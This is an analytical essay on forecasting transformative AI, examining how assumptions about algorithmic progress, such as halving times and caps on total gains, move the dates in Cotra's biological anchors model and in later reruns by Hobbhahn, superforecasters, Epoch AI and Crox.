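AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither number measures how much faster algorithms improve, because engineers can add more code without having more ideas, and a company can use 100 times as much compute for agents without getting 100 times as much research from them.

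AI models do well on some tests of research skill and poorly on others. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Leading models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem. But they rarely solve complex debugging problems, which make up a good deal of real research.

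The closest test of algorithmic progress itself is a METR experiment from July 2026, in which AI agents tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to exhaust the easy improvements quickly. Small gains can still be worth having at the scale of a large company. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose changes cut a language model's training time by 1%.

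If AI labour counts as research effort, its growth also makes the return to research harder to estimate. Counted this way, effort at OpenAI may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, the return is lower than the estimates from earlier years.

### The case for a fixed trend

A fixed halving time is simpler to use because a forecaster needs only one number. A research-driven model requires estimates of the return to research, the future growth of staff and compute, how easily one can replace the other, and when research tasks will be automated. Nobody has measured any of these well, and a mistake in one can cancel whatever accuracy the extra detail adds.

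The fixed trend is also a special case of the Jones equation, in which a and b are both zero and efficiency grows at a constant rate whatever researchers do. Erdil and colleagues say that adding data on research inputs often fails to improve on a model in which effort has no effect. Their clearest example is the productivity of the US economy from 1948 to 2014. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating a from b. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers made no difference.

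Research effort almost certainly matters, since researchers invent the algorithms, but steady growth hides its effect. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, a trend based on time alone fits the data as well as a model that includes effort. A fixed trend therefore forecasts well as long as research inputs keep growing at their past rate.

Research inputs can't keep growing at recent rates for long. A research workforce of 5,000 that grew 2.5-fold every year would exceed the world's population within 16 years. Compute can keep growing quickly for longer than the workforce can, but funding limits it too. Recent rates of algorithmic progress will therefore fall unless AI systems take over enough of the research or the return to research rises. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with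 strong track records gave 8%.

Cotra's longer halving times depend much less on growth in research than a threefold annual trend would. They could easily be too long while companies are still expanding, and about right afterwards if AI contributes little to research. If AI does most of the research before hiring and compute growth slow down, no constant halving time will fit the resulting progress.

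## Why are total gains capped, and have the caps held?

Any constant halving time gives strange results if it runs to 2100. With a halving every two years and no cap, Cotra's medium-horizon median would fall by twelve orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²², less than the AlphaStar run of 2019. It would also be lower than the short-horizon median, which halves every three years and would fall to about 3 × 10²³. Training a network on feedback that takes hours would then take less compute than training an otherwise identical network on feedback that takes seconds.

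Without a cap, the lifetime anchor's median would fall to about 10²¹ FLOP, even with its slow 3.5-year halving time. That is nearly a thousand times less than the brain computes between birth and age 32. Cotra's caps of two to five orders of magnitude rule out such results.

### Where the sizes of the caps come from

Cotra's stated reason is that a low requirement leaves less room for reduction. That explains why the lifetime cap, for example, is smaller than the evolution cap, but not why it is two orders of magnitude instead of one or four. Across the anchors, the caps grow by roughly one order of magnitude for every four in the 2020 requirement. Hadshar did not try to derive separate halving times for the six anchors from the tournament's forecasts, partly because Cotra's method for setting those times was not very transparent.

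One interpretation is that each anchor makes a different assumption about how good the algorithms of 2020 already were. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the lifetime anchor implies that machine learning is roughly as efficient as human learning. The evolution anchor treats natural selection as an enormous search through possible brains and environments. If training a transformative model would take as much computation as that search, today's methods must waste almost all of it, so they have a lot of room to improve. The genome anchor is in between, because it assumes researchers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, by calculating which small changes to a model will help.

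On this reading, it makes sense that the anchors' medians move closer together, from a span of thirteen orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten in 2100. It is less clear why the caps should close less than a quarter of the gap. Whichever anchor is right about 2020, researchers are looking for the same best algorithm, so disagreement about how inefficient the old methods were should matter less as researchers approach it.

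### How soon progress would reach each cap

The table shows how many years after 2020 each anchor reaches its cap, assuming progress continues at a constant rate and stops suddenly at the cap. The slowest measured rate, 1.6x a year, is the low estimate for GPT-2, counting only FLOP.

| Anchor | Cap | Cotra's halving time | 1.6x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 OOM | 23 years | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
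| Short horizon | 2 OOM | 20 years | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| Genome | 3 OOM | 30 years | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 OOM | 20 years | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| Long horizon | 4 OOM | 27 years | 19.6 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| Evolution | 5 OOM | 33 years | 24.5 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

With Cotra's halving times, algorithms keep improving until about the middle of the century. If compute requirements instead fall threefold a year, progress reaches the two smallest caps in early 2024 and the largest in 2030. At tenfold a year, it would have reached all six caps by the start of 2025. The faster the assumed rate, the more the forecast depends on the caps, which are supported by even less evidence than the halving times.

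### Measured progress since 2020

A threefold reduction each year for six years compounds to a 729-fold reduction, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. That is well above the cap of two orders of magnitude that Cotra set for the whole century on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the forecast's weight. The genome and medium-horizon anchors, which have another 40%, would reach their caps about four months after those six years.

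Other measurements give a less uniform picture.

| Measurement | Reduction | In orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess of 10x a year, for six years | 1,000,000x | 6.0 |
| The usual estimate of 3x a year, for six years | 729x | 2.9 |
| Compute to pre-train a model at GPT-3's level | 170x | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 with better data, 2.2x a year for six years | 113x | 2.1 |
| GPT-2, FLOP only, 1.6x to 1.7x a year for six years | 17x to 24x | 1.2 to 1.4 |

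The GPT-3 figure is from *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay that estimates what OpenAI would need to produce a model of that level with newer methods. It is the most natural comparison with the caps because GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and so represents the algorithms Cotra started from. But nobody has carried out the training run it describes, and the essay calls the concepts involved "inherently fuzzy".

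The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for GPT-2's loss would also exceed the smaller caps, but most of it seems to come from higher throughput. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and the effect of scale.

The caps also imply that progress should have slowed by now. With a cap of two orders of magnitude and an initial rate of threefold a year, the smooth curve described earlier would have slowed progress to about 1.25-fold a year by 2026. Most estimates of the rate for language models since 2023 are at least as high as those for earlier years. The estimates use different methods, so they don't establish that progress sped up, but a slowdown that large should still be visible in them.

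One defense of the caps is that all of these measurements are for tasks other than the one Cotra cares about. Epoch AI's staff expected gains in vision to transfer imperfectly, with a multiplier of 0.66. If the same multiplier applies to gains on language benchmarks, 2.9 orders of magnitude become 1.9, which is just within the smallest caps.

Part of the measured gain comes from better text, but Cotra's description of incremental progress doesn't mention data. If she meant the caps to cover only architectures and learning algorithms, that part of the gain isn't evidence against them. The caps may then hold for algorithms, but the forecast would still leave out the savings from data because it has no other term for them.

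If algorithmic gains shrink with scale, the caps are more likely to hold than they seem, but if gains grow with scale, progress has already exceeded them by a wider margin.

Some of the progress since 2020 may already be included in Cotra's 2020 numbers, which allow for two to five years of further research. At threefold a year, that amounts to 1.0 to 2.4 orders of magnitude. Subtracting it from 2.9 leaves 0.5 to 1.9, which is below even the smallest cap. Finally, the threefold estimate may be too high. In the extreme case under Whitfill's objection, the true rate is a ninth of the estimate, and compute requirements have only halved since 2020.

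If any one of these replies is right, the smallest caps may still hold in 2026, but Cotra meant them to hold until 2100. The remaining room would be gone in about four months with the transfer discount, or about three years with the full five-year head start. A cap of two orders of magnitude can last the rest of the century only if most of the measured progress is irrelevant to transformative models or progress is about to stop. If the tenfold estimate is right, the caps of four and five orders of magnitude have failed too. Otherwise, they have not really been tested.

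### What could set a real limit

We can calculate a limit on the savings from some parts of training. EfficientNet matched AlexNet with only 4 passes through the ImageNet photographs. Cutting that to one pass would save at most another factor of four, and after that researchers would have to leave photographs out. One of the forecasting teams whose reasons Hadshar collected thought there were hard limits on the computation needed to learn a strong image classifier. It also calculated that if the trend continues, matching AlexNet in 2030 will take 9,768 times less compute than AlexNet did, or 222 times less than EfficientNet. If fewer passes supply a factor of four, each pass has to use about 55 times less compute, but compute per pass only halved in the seven years to 2019.

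Gains from correcting mistakes also run out. Once developers have the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data right, for example, they can gain nothing more by adjusting it. But limits like these apply to one method at a time. Adding up the possible improvements to an LSTM would not have revealed the limit for language models, because the largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

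The human brain is better evidence about the total possible gains. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, by which time a person can do the work that a transformative model would have to do. The caps keep every anchor's compute requirement far above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Anchor | Lowest median the cap allows | Multiple of one human lifetime's computation |
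|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 |
| Short horizon | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 300,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 million |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 30 million |
| Long horizon | 10³⁴ FLOP | 10 billion |
| Evolution | 10³⁶ FLOP | 1 trillion |

For the lifetime anchor, this gap doesn't depend much on how fast the brain computes, because the anchor is a multiple of the brain's computation. Its median started four orders of magnitude above the brain's computation, or three before Cotra removed the amounts of compute that were already cheap. Either way, lowering the requirement to the brain's level would take more algorithmic progress than the cap allows.

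Most of the room for algorithmic progress is in reducing how much experience a model needs. Cotra assumes a network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, only ten times what the brain uses. At that rate, the medium-horizon requirement equals about 100 billion years of experience. If algorithmic progress reaches its cap of a thousandfold, and a factor of ten of that comes from reducing the network's compute per second to the brain's level, training would still take a billion years of experience, compared with about thirty for a person.

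A human lifetime's computation includes none of the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a brain able to learn quickly, which is why Cotra has an evolution anchor. But a developer with an equally good starting point would not have to repeat evolution's search in every training run, and the result of that search fits into a genome of about 750 million bytes. The disagreement is about whether researchers can find such a starting point with little computation. The brain is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what anyone will achieve by 2100.

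A dispute about learning to drive raises a similar point. A teenager learns in about 30 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, the view that this gap shows much better algorithms must be waiting to be found. In reply, Byrnes denied making this argument and agreed that the comparison is unfair because the teenager also has years of life experience. But Byrnes added that no known generic learning algorithm could produce a self-driving car by roaming around for the equivalent of 18 years. Counting earlier experience shrinks the gap for driving but not the gap in the table, where the human figure already covers everything from birth to age 32.

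Nor does the brain have to be the limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note, estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about twelve orders of magnitude. The estimate has two parts:

- **Catching up with the brain: 5 orders of magnitude.** Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and that each of its operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. A human lifetime takes 10²⁴.
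- **Going beyond the brain: 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.** People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Evolution is also a blind search, and it had to build brains within biological constraints.

Together these give a range of 9 to 15, with 12 as the midpoint. The first part depends heavily on the figure for GPT-6. If a model of that ability took 10²⁷ FLOP, the range would be 7 to 13. The second part is based largely on people's guesses, and some of the gains may be smaller than they seem. If children spend much of their first years learning how the physical world works, and evolution has already made them good at it, better schooling would not save much. But even 7, the bottom of the lower range, is above Cotra's largest cap, and Forethought starts from a later model's algorithms, which already include several more years of progress.

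Forethought estimates how far software could improve in principle, setting aside human constraints, while Cotra's caps have to reflect what researchers will actually find by 2100. Ideas could become so hard to find that progress stalls with ten orders of magnitude of improvement still possible. That would be a reason for low caps, but the caps should then depend on how much research people do over the century, and Cotra's are fixed.

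Physics and mathematics give little help in setting the caps. The best-known physical bound on computing is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Forethought calculates that chips could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before reaching it. This limits how many FLOP chips can perform per joule, but not how many FLOP a training run needs. Mathematically, training must set every parameter at least once, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations for Cotra's network. That minimum is more than nine orders of magnitude below a human lifetime's computation, so it rules out nothing that anyone has proposed.

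### The ceiling in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

The Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI built three years after Cotra's forecast, also caps algorithmic progress but treats the cap as uncertain. Each run of the simulation draws a cap from a distribution that Epoch AI based on a poll of its staff. The median is about 5.2 orders of magnitude, with an 80% range from 2.2 to 12. There is about a 7% chance that the cap is two orders of magnitude or less, and a 20% chance that it is three or less.

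These ceilings are relative to 2023, while Cotra's caps are relative to 2020. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year would add 1.4 orders of magnitude over those three years. Epoch AI's median would then be about 6.6 orders of magnitude on Cotra's scale, above all six of her caps, including the one for evolution.

Progress also slows down later in Epoch AI's model. If v is the gain that the trend alone would produce and l is the ceiling, the actual gain is

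l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

When the trend gain v is a hundredth of the ceiling l, the formula reduces the gain by only about half a percent. When the trend reaches the ceiling, the actual gain is 63% of the ceiling, or 0.2 orders of magnitude below it. At the same point, the smooth version of Cotra's medium-horizon cap falls short by 0.7 orders of magnitude, because it smooths the logarithm of the gain instead of the gain itself.

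With Epoch AI's median multiplier and the rate in its main text, algorithms improve by about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year and reach the median ceiling in around twenty years. In Cotra's anchors, they take 20 to 33 years to reach the ceiling. Epoch AI's staff therefore expected faster progress and larger total gains than Cotra did, over a similar period.

Epoch AI draws the ceiling on gains from a distribution, which allows for surprisingly large gains that Cotra's fixed caps rule out. But it draws the ceiling independently of the compute requirement, so a simulation that starts with a very low requirement is as likely to get a high ceiling as one that starts with a very high requirement. Cotra's argument that anchors with lower compute requirements have less room for improvement is reasonable even if her caps are too low. A better model would still tie the caps to the requirement, but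 make them higher and uncertain.

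## How far do these assumptions move the forecast date?

For the medium-horizon anchor, the halving time and the cap matter mainly in combination. Speeding up algorithmic progress to threefold a year doesn't change the forecast date, because the cap still limits the total gain. Removing the cap but keeping Cotra's slow rate brings the date forward by about a year. Making both changes brings it forward by more than a decade.

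### One crossing date by hand

In Cotra's model, the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a project can afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 75 million times as much, or about 26.2 doublings. Cheaper hardware closes 0.4 doublings of this gap each year and higher spending another 0.5. If t is the number of years after the start of 2025, and A(t) is the number of times the requirement has halved since 2020, the run becomes affordable when

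0.9t + A(t) = 26.2.

With a two-year halving time, the compute requirement falls by the maximum of three orders of magnitude, or just under ten halvings, by 2040. Hardware and spending take 18 years to supply the remaining 16.2 doublings, so available compute meets the requirement in about 2043.

If the requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches the cap in 2026 instead of 2040. Hardware and spending still have to supply the same 16.2 doublings, so the lines again cross in about 2043. Without the cap, A(t) is 1.58 × (t + 5), and the lines cross in about 2032. By then, algorithms would have cut the requirement by 5.9 orders of magnitude, which is almost twice Cotra's cap but still below Epoch AI's median ceiling.

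The table shows results from the same equation under other settings. The calculation assumes a single anchor, a cap that stops progress suddenly, and no ceiling on spending.

| Setting | Crossing year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's: two-year halving time, cap of 3 OOM | 2043 |
| No algorithmic progress | 2054 |
| Halving time of 3.5 years, same cap | 2046 |
| 3x a year, same cap | 2043 |
| Two-year halving time, no cap | 2042 |
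| 3x a year, cap of 4 OOM | 2039 |
| 3x a year, cap of 5 OOM | 2036 |
| 3x a year, no cap | 2032 |
| 10x a year, no cap | 2027 |

Once algorithmic progress has reached the cap, raising the cap by one order of magnitude brings the forecast date forward by 3.7 years, because hardware and spending would take that long to supply the same factor of ten.

Some corrections to other inputs move the forecast date about as much as an extra order of magnitude of algorithmic progress would. Hadshar reports that in 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. In the hand calculation, this revision alone moves the crossing from 2043 to 2040.

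### From one anchor to the whole forecast

With the smooth curve described earlier and a two-year halving time, algorithmic progress has cut compute requirements by only about 2.5 of the possible three orders of magnitude by 2043, so the lines cross in about 2045. If requirements instead fall threefold a year, the curve is almost flat by 2043 and the lines still cross that year. Faster progress therefore brings the date forward by about two years under a smooth cap, but doesn't change it under a sudden one.

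The ceiling on spending matters more for the anchors that require more compute. If the US economy grows from about $21 trillion in 2020 at the 3% a year Cotra assumes, spending would reach its limit of 1% of GDP in about 2042. After that, hardware and spending together add only 0.44 doublings of compute a year instead of 0.9, so an extra order of magnitude of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date 7.5 years earlier instead of 3.7.

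Applying this ceiling to the median of each anchor gives the following dates.

| Anchor | No algorithmic progress | Cotra's halving times and caps | 3x a year, Cotra's caps | 3x a year, no caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2030 | 2028 | By 2025 | By 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2059 | 2042 | 2039 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2066 | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | After 2100 | 2063 | 2063 | 2037 |
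| Evolution | After 2100 | 2078 or later | 2078 or later | 2041 |

(The evolution date depends on exactly where hardware prices stop falling. Cotra's spreadsheet allows a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which is 6.4 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level and gives 2078. The round figure of six orders of magnitude in Epoch AI's summary would push the date past 2100.)

With Cotra's caps, making progress three times as fast doesn't change the dates for the three anchors with the highest compute requirements, which carry 55% of the weight. Without the caps, all six medians become affordable by 2041, and the long-horizon date moves by 26 years. Fast progress also makes the choice between anchors less important. Each order of magnitude in the requirement then shifts the date by about 1.3 years, so even a disagreement of ten orders of magnitude shifts it by only about 13 years.

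Cotra's median forecast is 2052, later than the year when a project can first afford the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement (2043 or 2044). In that earlier year, the medium-horizon anchor contributes only half of its 30% weight. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors contribute most of their combined 25%, the genome anchor around half of its 10%, and the long-horizon anchor very little. The total is still somewhat below 50%, and the model's smooth curves delay the median further.

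The combined median therefore reflects a mixture of hypotheses rather than any single one. The economist David Roodman objected in a 2020 review, summarised in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, that the anchors contradict one another, so mixing them expresses uncertainty about which framework is right as well as about the numbers within each. The same change to algorithmic progress can move one framework's forecast by decades and leave another's unchanged.

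If algorithms improve threefold a year without a cap, the compute requirement falls at the same rate for every anchor, so the median forecast date for the whole mixture depends on a single point in the 2020 distribution. If that point is between 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, the median falls roughly between 2032 and 2035, compared with 2052 in Cotra's version.

The forecast was meant to inform decisions at Open Philanthropy, and Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold there was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Under her settings, only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors have median compute requirements that become affordable by 2036, and together they have a quarter of the weight. If requirements instead fall threefold a year without caps, the genome and medium-horizon medians also become affordable by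 then, bringing the combined weight to 65%.

Assumptions about algorithms have a smaller effect on the probability of transformative AI by 2100. Nostalgebraist ran the equivalent test for hardware. With no improvement over 2020 computers, Cotra's model gives a 34% chance of an affordable transformative model by 2100. An 864-fold improvement raises this to 52%, and the full improvement Cotra assumes, almost seven orders of magnitude, raises it to 78%. Each order of magnitude adds about six percentage points.

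The same rate applies to gains from algorithms. Cotra's caps average 3.1 orders of magnitude when weighted by anchor, so algorithmic progress accounts for roughly 20 of the 78 points. Raising every cap by one order of magnitude would add about six more points.

### Cotra's conservative and aggressive scenarios

Cotra's alternative scenarios cover a wide range of dates, but according to Karnofsky, nearly all of her approaches give a high probability of transformative AI this century. One of the conservative assumptions is a starting budget of $300 million, instead of $1 billion, for the largest training run of 2025. In the hand calculation, that change alone delays the medium-horizon crossing by about two years.

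*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an essay from February 2022, points out that under the conservative assumptions, the evolution anchor still requires far more compute than a project could afford in 2100. This is weak evidence about algorithmic progress in particular. Even with Cotra's best-guess inputs, a project in 2100 can afford only about 10³⁶ FLOP, which is roughly the evolution anchor's median requirement after algorithms have improved by five orders of magnitude. A modest reduction in spending or hardware progress would therefore make the anchor unaffordable, whatever the halving time.

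### Hobbhahn's faster halving times

Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with a faster halving time and several other changes. The best-guess version moved the median from 2052 to 2036, and an aggressive version moved it to 2032. A third version, which Hobbhahn called an "independent impression", gave 2041.

| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, independent impression |
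|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Model's computing power compared with the brain's | 10x | 0.3x | 0.1x | 0.6x |
| Combined weight of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% | 40% |
| Combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
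| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

Hobbhahn tried to change as few inputs as possible and does not list the caps among the changes, so the rerun appears to keep Cotra's caps. If so, the faster halving time can explain only a small part of the 16-year difference.

The assumed model size has a much larger effect than the halving time. The best guess cuts the model's computing power by 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the number of parameters (P) falls by the same factor and training data grow as P^0.8, as in Cotra's worked example, the neural network anchors need about 500 times less training compute. In the hand calculation, this moves the medium-horizon crossing from 2043 to mid-2035. Shortening the halving time to 1.45 years, the middle of Hobbhahn's range, then brings the date forward by only about two more years.

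Those two years come from combining the changes. With Cotra's larger model, the shorter halving time would have no effect, because the requirement would reach its cap before the crossing either way. With the smaller model, the crossing comes early enough for the speed of progress towards the cap to affect its date. An analyst could therefore attribute either zero or two years to the halving time, depending on which input they change first.

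Other inputs also move the forecast date. Hobbhahn's independent impression and best guess use the same algorithmic halving times, but the independent impression has a median five years later. The two versions differ in hardware, model size and weights. Hobbhahn adjusted the weights partly to allow for events outside the model, such as wars and pandemics.

A 2022 rerun by Astral Codex Ten moved the median later, from 2052 to about 2065, even though it shortened the algorithmic halving time to 1.5 years. It also lengthened the hardware halving time to 3.5 years, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth to 2%, and changed the weights. Spending in this version reaches its ceiling in about 2035, and faster algorithmic progress would do little to make up for that because the caps on total algorithmic progress are unchanged.

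### Superforecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Eighty of them were *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. Hadshar and colleagues at the institute entered the superforecasters' answers to related questions in Cotra's spreadsheet, keeping her compute requirements, weights and caps.

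| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, most aggressive | Superforecasters, most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
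| Spending doubling time | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median | About 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their inputs still made the median date about 40 years later. Slower spending growth was the largest cause, followed by slower falls in hardware prices. The hand calculation gives a similar ranking. Changing only the algorithmic halving time leaves the medium-horizon crossing in 2043. The superforecasters' hardware trend alone moves it to 2047, their starting budget to 2048, and their spending growth to 2056. All their inputs together move it to 2081.

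Hadshar also tested the algorithmic input separately. The superforecasters had answered a question about image classification, so Hadshar applied the same slowdown to their answer that Cotra had applied to her own benchmark rates. Hadshar estimated this slowdown at a factor of 1.7, which lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years. The change barely affected the model's output.

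That result depends on the caps. From a 2025 start, the medium-horizon requirement reaches its cap in 2041 with the shorter halving time and in 2052 with the longer one, both decades before the median of 2090. Even the evolution anchor reaches its cap by 2070. The test shows that the halving time has little effect on the forecast date when the caps are held fixed, but it doesn't measure the effect of the whole treatment of algorithmic progress.

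The tournament's questions did not cover the cap, but removing it has a large effect. In the hand calculation, the superforecasters' budgets, hardware prices and 1.6-year halving time give a medium-horizon crossing in 2081 with the cap and in 2052 without it, a difference of 29 years. With a 2.7-year halving time and no cap, the crossing is in 2064, so the change in halving time that barely mattered in Hadshar's test moves the date by about 12 years.

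Algorithmic progress matters more in this rerun because hardware and spending grow more slowly. Together they close the gap by only 0.36 doublings a year, so an extra order of magnitude of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date about nine years earlier, instead of 3.7.

The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, which gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They did not forecast the 2020 compute requirement, and the model is very sensitive to it. One reader of the analysis reported that replacing Cotra's distribution for this requirement with a lower one, and changing nothing else, brought the median date to about 2030.

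Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts into the Direct Approach model. The superforecasters' inputs moved its median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. Growth in spending was again the largest cause of the difference, but the effect of algorithmic progress was nearly as large.

The superforecasters' predictions about algorithms had opposite effects in the two models. They predicted that compute requirements would halve every 1.6 years, a fall of about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. This is faster than Cotra assumed but slower than Epoch AI's range of 0.21 to 0.65. The rate also has more influence in the Direct Approach model because its ceiling on algorithmic progress is usually higher than Cotra's caps.

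### The uncertainty that point estimates leave out

All of these reruns replace one set of fixed numbers with another. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection to fixed numbers as Hobbhahn, and argues that a forecast with realistic uncertainty about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress would be too wide to add much to what people already believed. The essay started from the view that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and Cotra's model did not narrow that range substantially.

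Using a single value for an uncertain assumption can also produce a date that the forecaster doesn't expect under any of the possibilities considered. Suppose a forecaster is confident that algorithms improve threefold a year, but thinks a cap of three orders of magnitude and no cap at all are equally likely. Crossings in 2043 and 2032 are then equally likely. Entering a compromise cap of 4.5 orders of magnitude gives a date in 2037, without showing the 11-year gap between the two possibilities.

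According to the essay, realistic uncertainty should make the forecast later as well as wider, mainly because there is an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware projections are too optimistic. One reader replied that extra uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, and so should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. Both effects are possible, because adding uncertainty around the same central estimate makes very early and very late dates more likely, while expecting slower hardware progress moves the central estimate later.

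How much wider the forecast should be depends on how large the added uncertainty is relative to the uncertainty already in the model. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the standard deviation is five orders of magnitude for the 2020 requirement and two for the total gain from algorithms. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4, which is only 8% wider than before. Similarly, when asked a related question, Cotra told Filan that the uncertainty from considerations outside the model was considerable, but probably smaller than the 22 orders of magnitude inside it.

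For algorithmic progress, a wrong central estimate can therefore matter more than leaving out the uncertainty around it. Raising the expected gain by three orders of magnitude shifts the whole distribution by the same amount. That moves the forecast date by 11 years while spending is still growing at Cotra's rate, and by more than 20 years once spending reaches the ceiling.

However, errors in different inputs may not be independent. The essay suggests that slower hardware progress could also slow algorithmic progress, which would happen if researchers need larger experiments to find better algorithms. Suppose hardware also has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If its errors are independent of those in algorithms, the combined standard deviation is about 5.7 orders of magnitude. If the two are perfectly correlated, it is 6.4, and both the early and late ends of the forecast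 are more likely than if the errors were independent.

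## Did underestimating algorithmic progress make the 2020 forecast too late?

By early 2026, Cotra's 2052 median looked about twenty years late. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said current opinion placed AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a person can) between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He argues that Cotra's framework was sound and that most of the error came from one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. AI has improved since 2020 mainly because companies used more compute, better algorithms have multiplied the effect of that compute, and nobody has needed a new paradigm. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200% a year, or threefold. On his account, correcting this input alone would have brought the forecast very close to what people expect now.

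### Rerunning Davidson's model with newer data

Alexander's main evidence is an update that John Crox published in February 2025. Crox used growth rates measured by Epoch AI to rerun Davidson's model, the version of Cotra's forecast in which progress depends on research spending. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model then gives AGI in 2030. Crox did get that result, but only partly because of the new growth rates, since Crox also changed the compute requirement.

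The first change raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x. To make algorithms improve 3x a year, Crox kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for the return to research and set research inputs to grow 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

The second change cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, with the first two taking automation from 1% to 20%. A system at 2.5% is about 0.6 orders of magnitude past the 1% level, which leaves 5.4 between 10²⁷ FLOP and full automation.

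| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average across Crox's scenarios | 2030 |

(Alexander gives 2043 for Davidson's original median. The scenarios behind the last row range from 2026 to 2035, and most of them assume that growth slows.)

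Faster growth, including growth in physical compute, makes the date five or six years earlier on its own. The lower compute requirement makes it eight years earlier. So Crox's update doesn't show that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the forecast from the 2040s to 2030.

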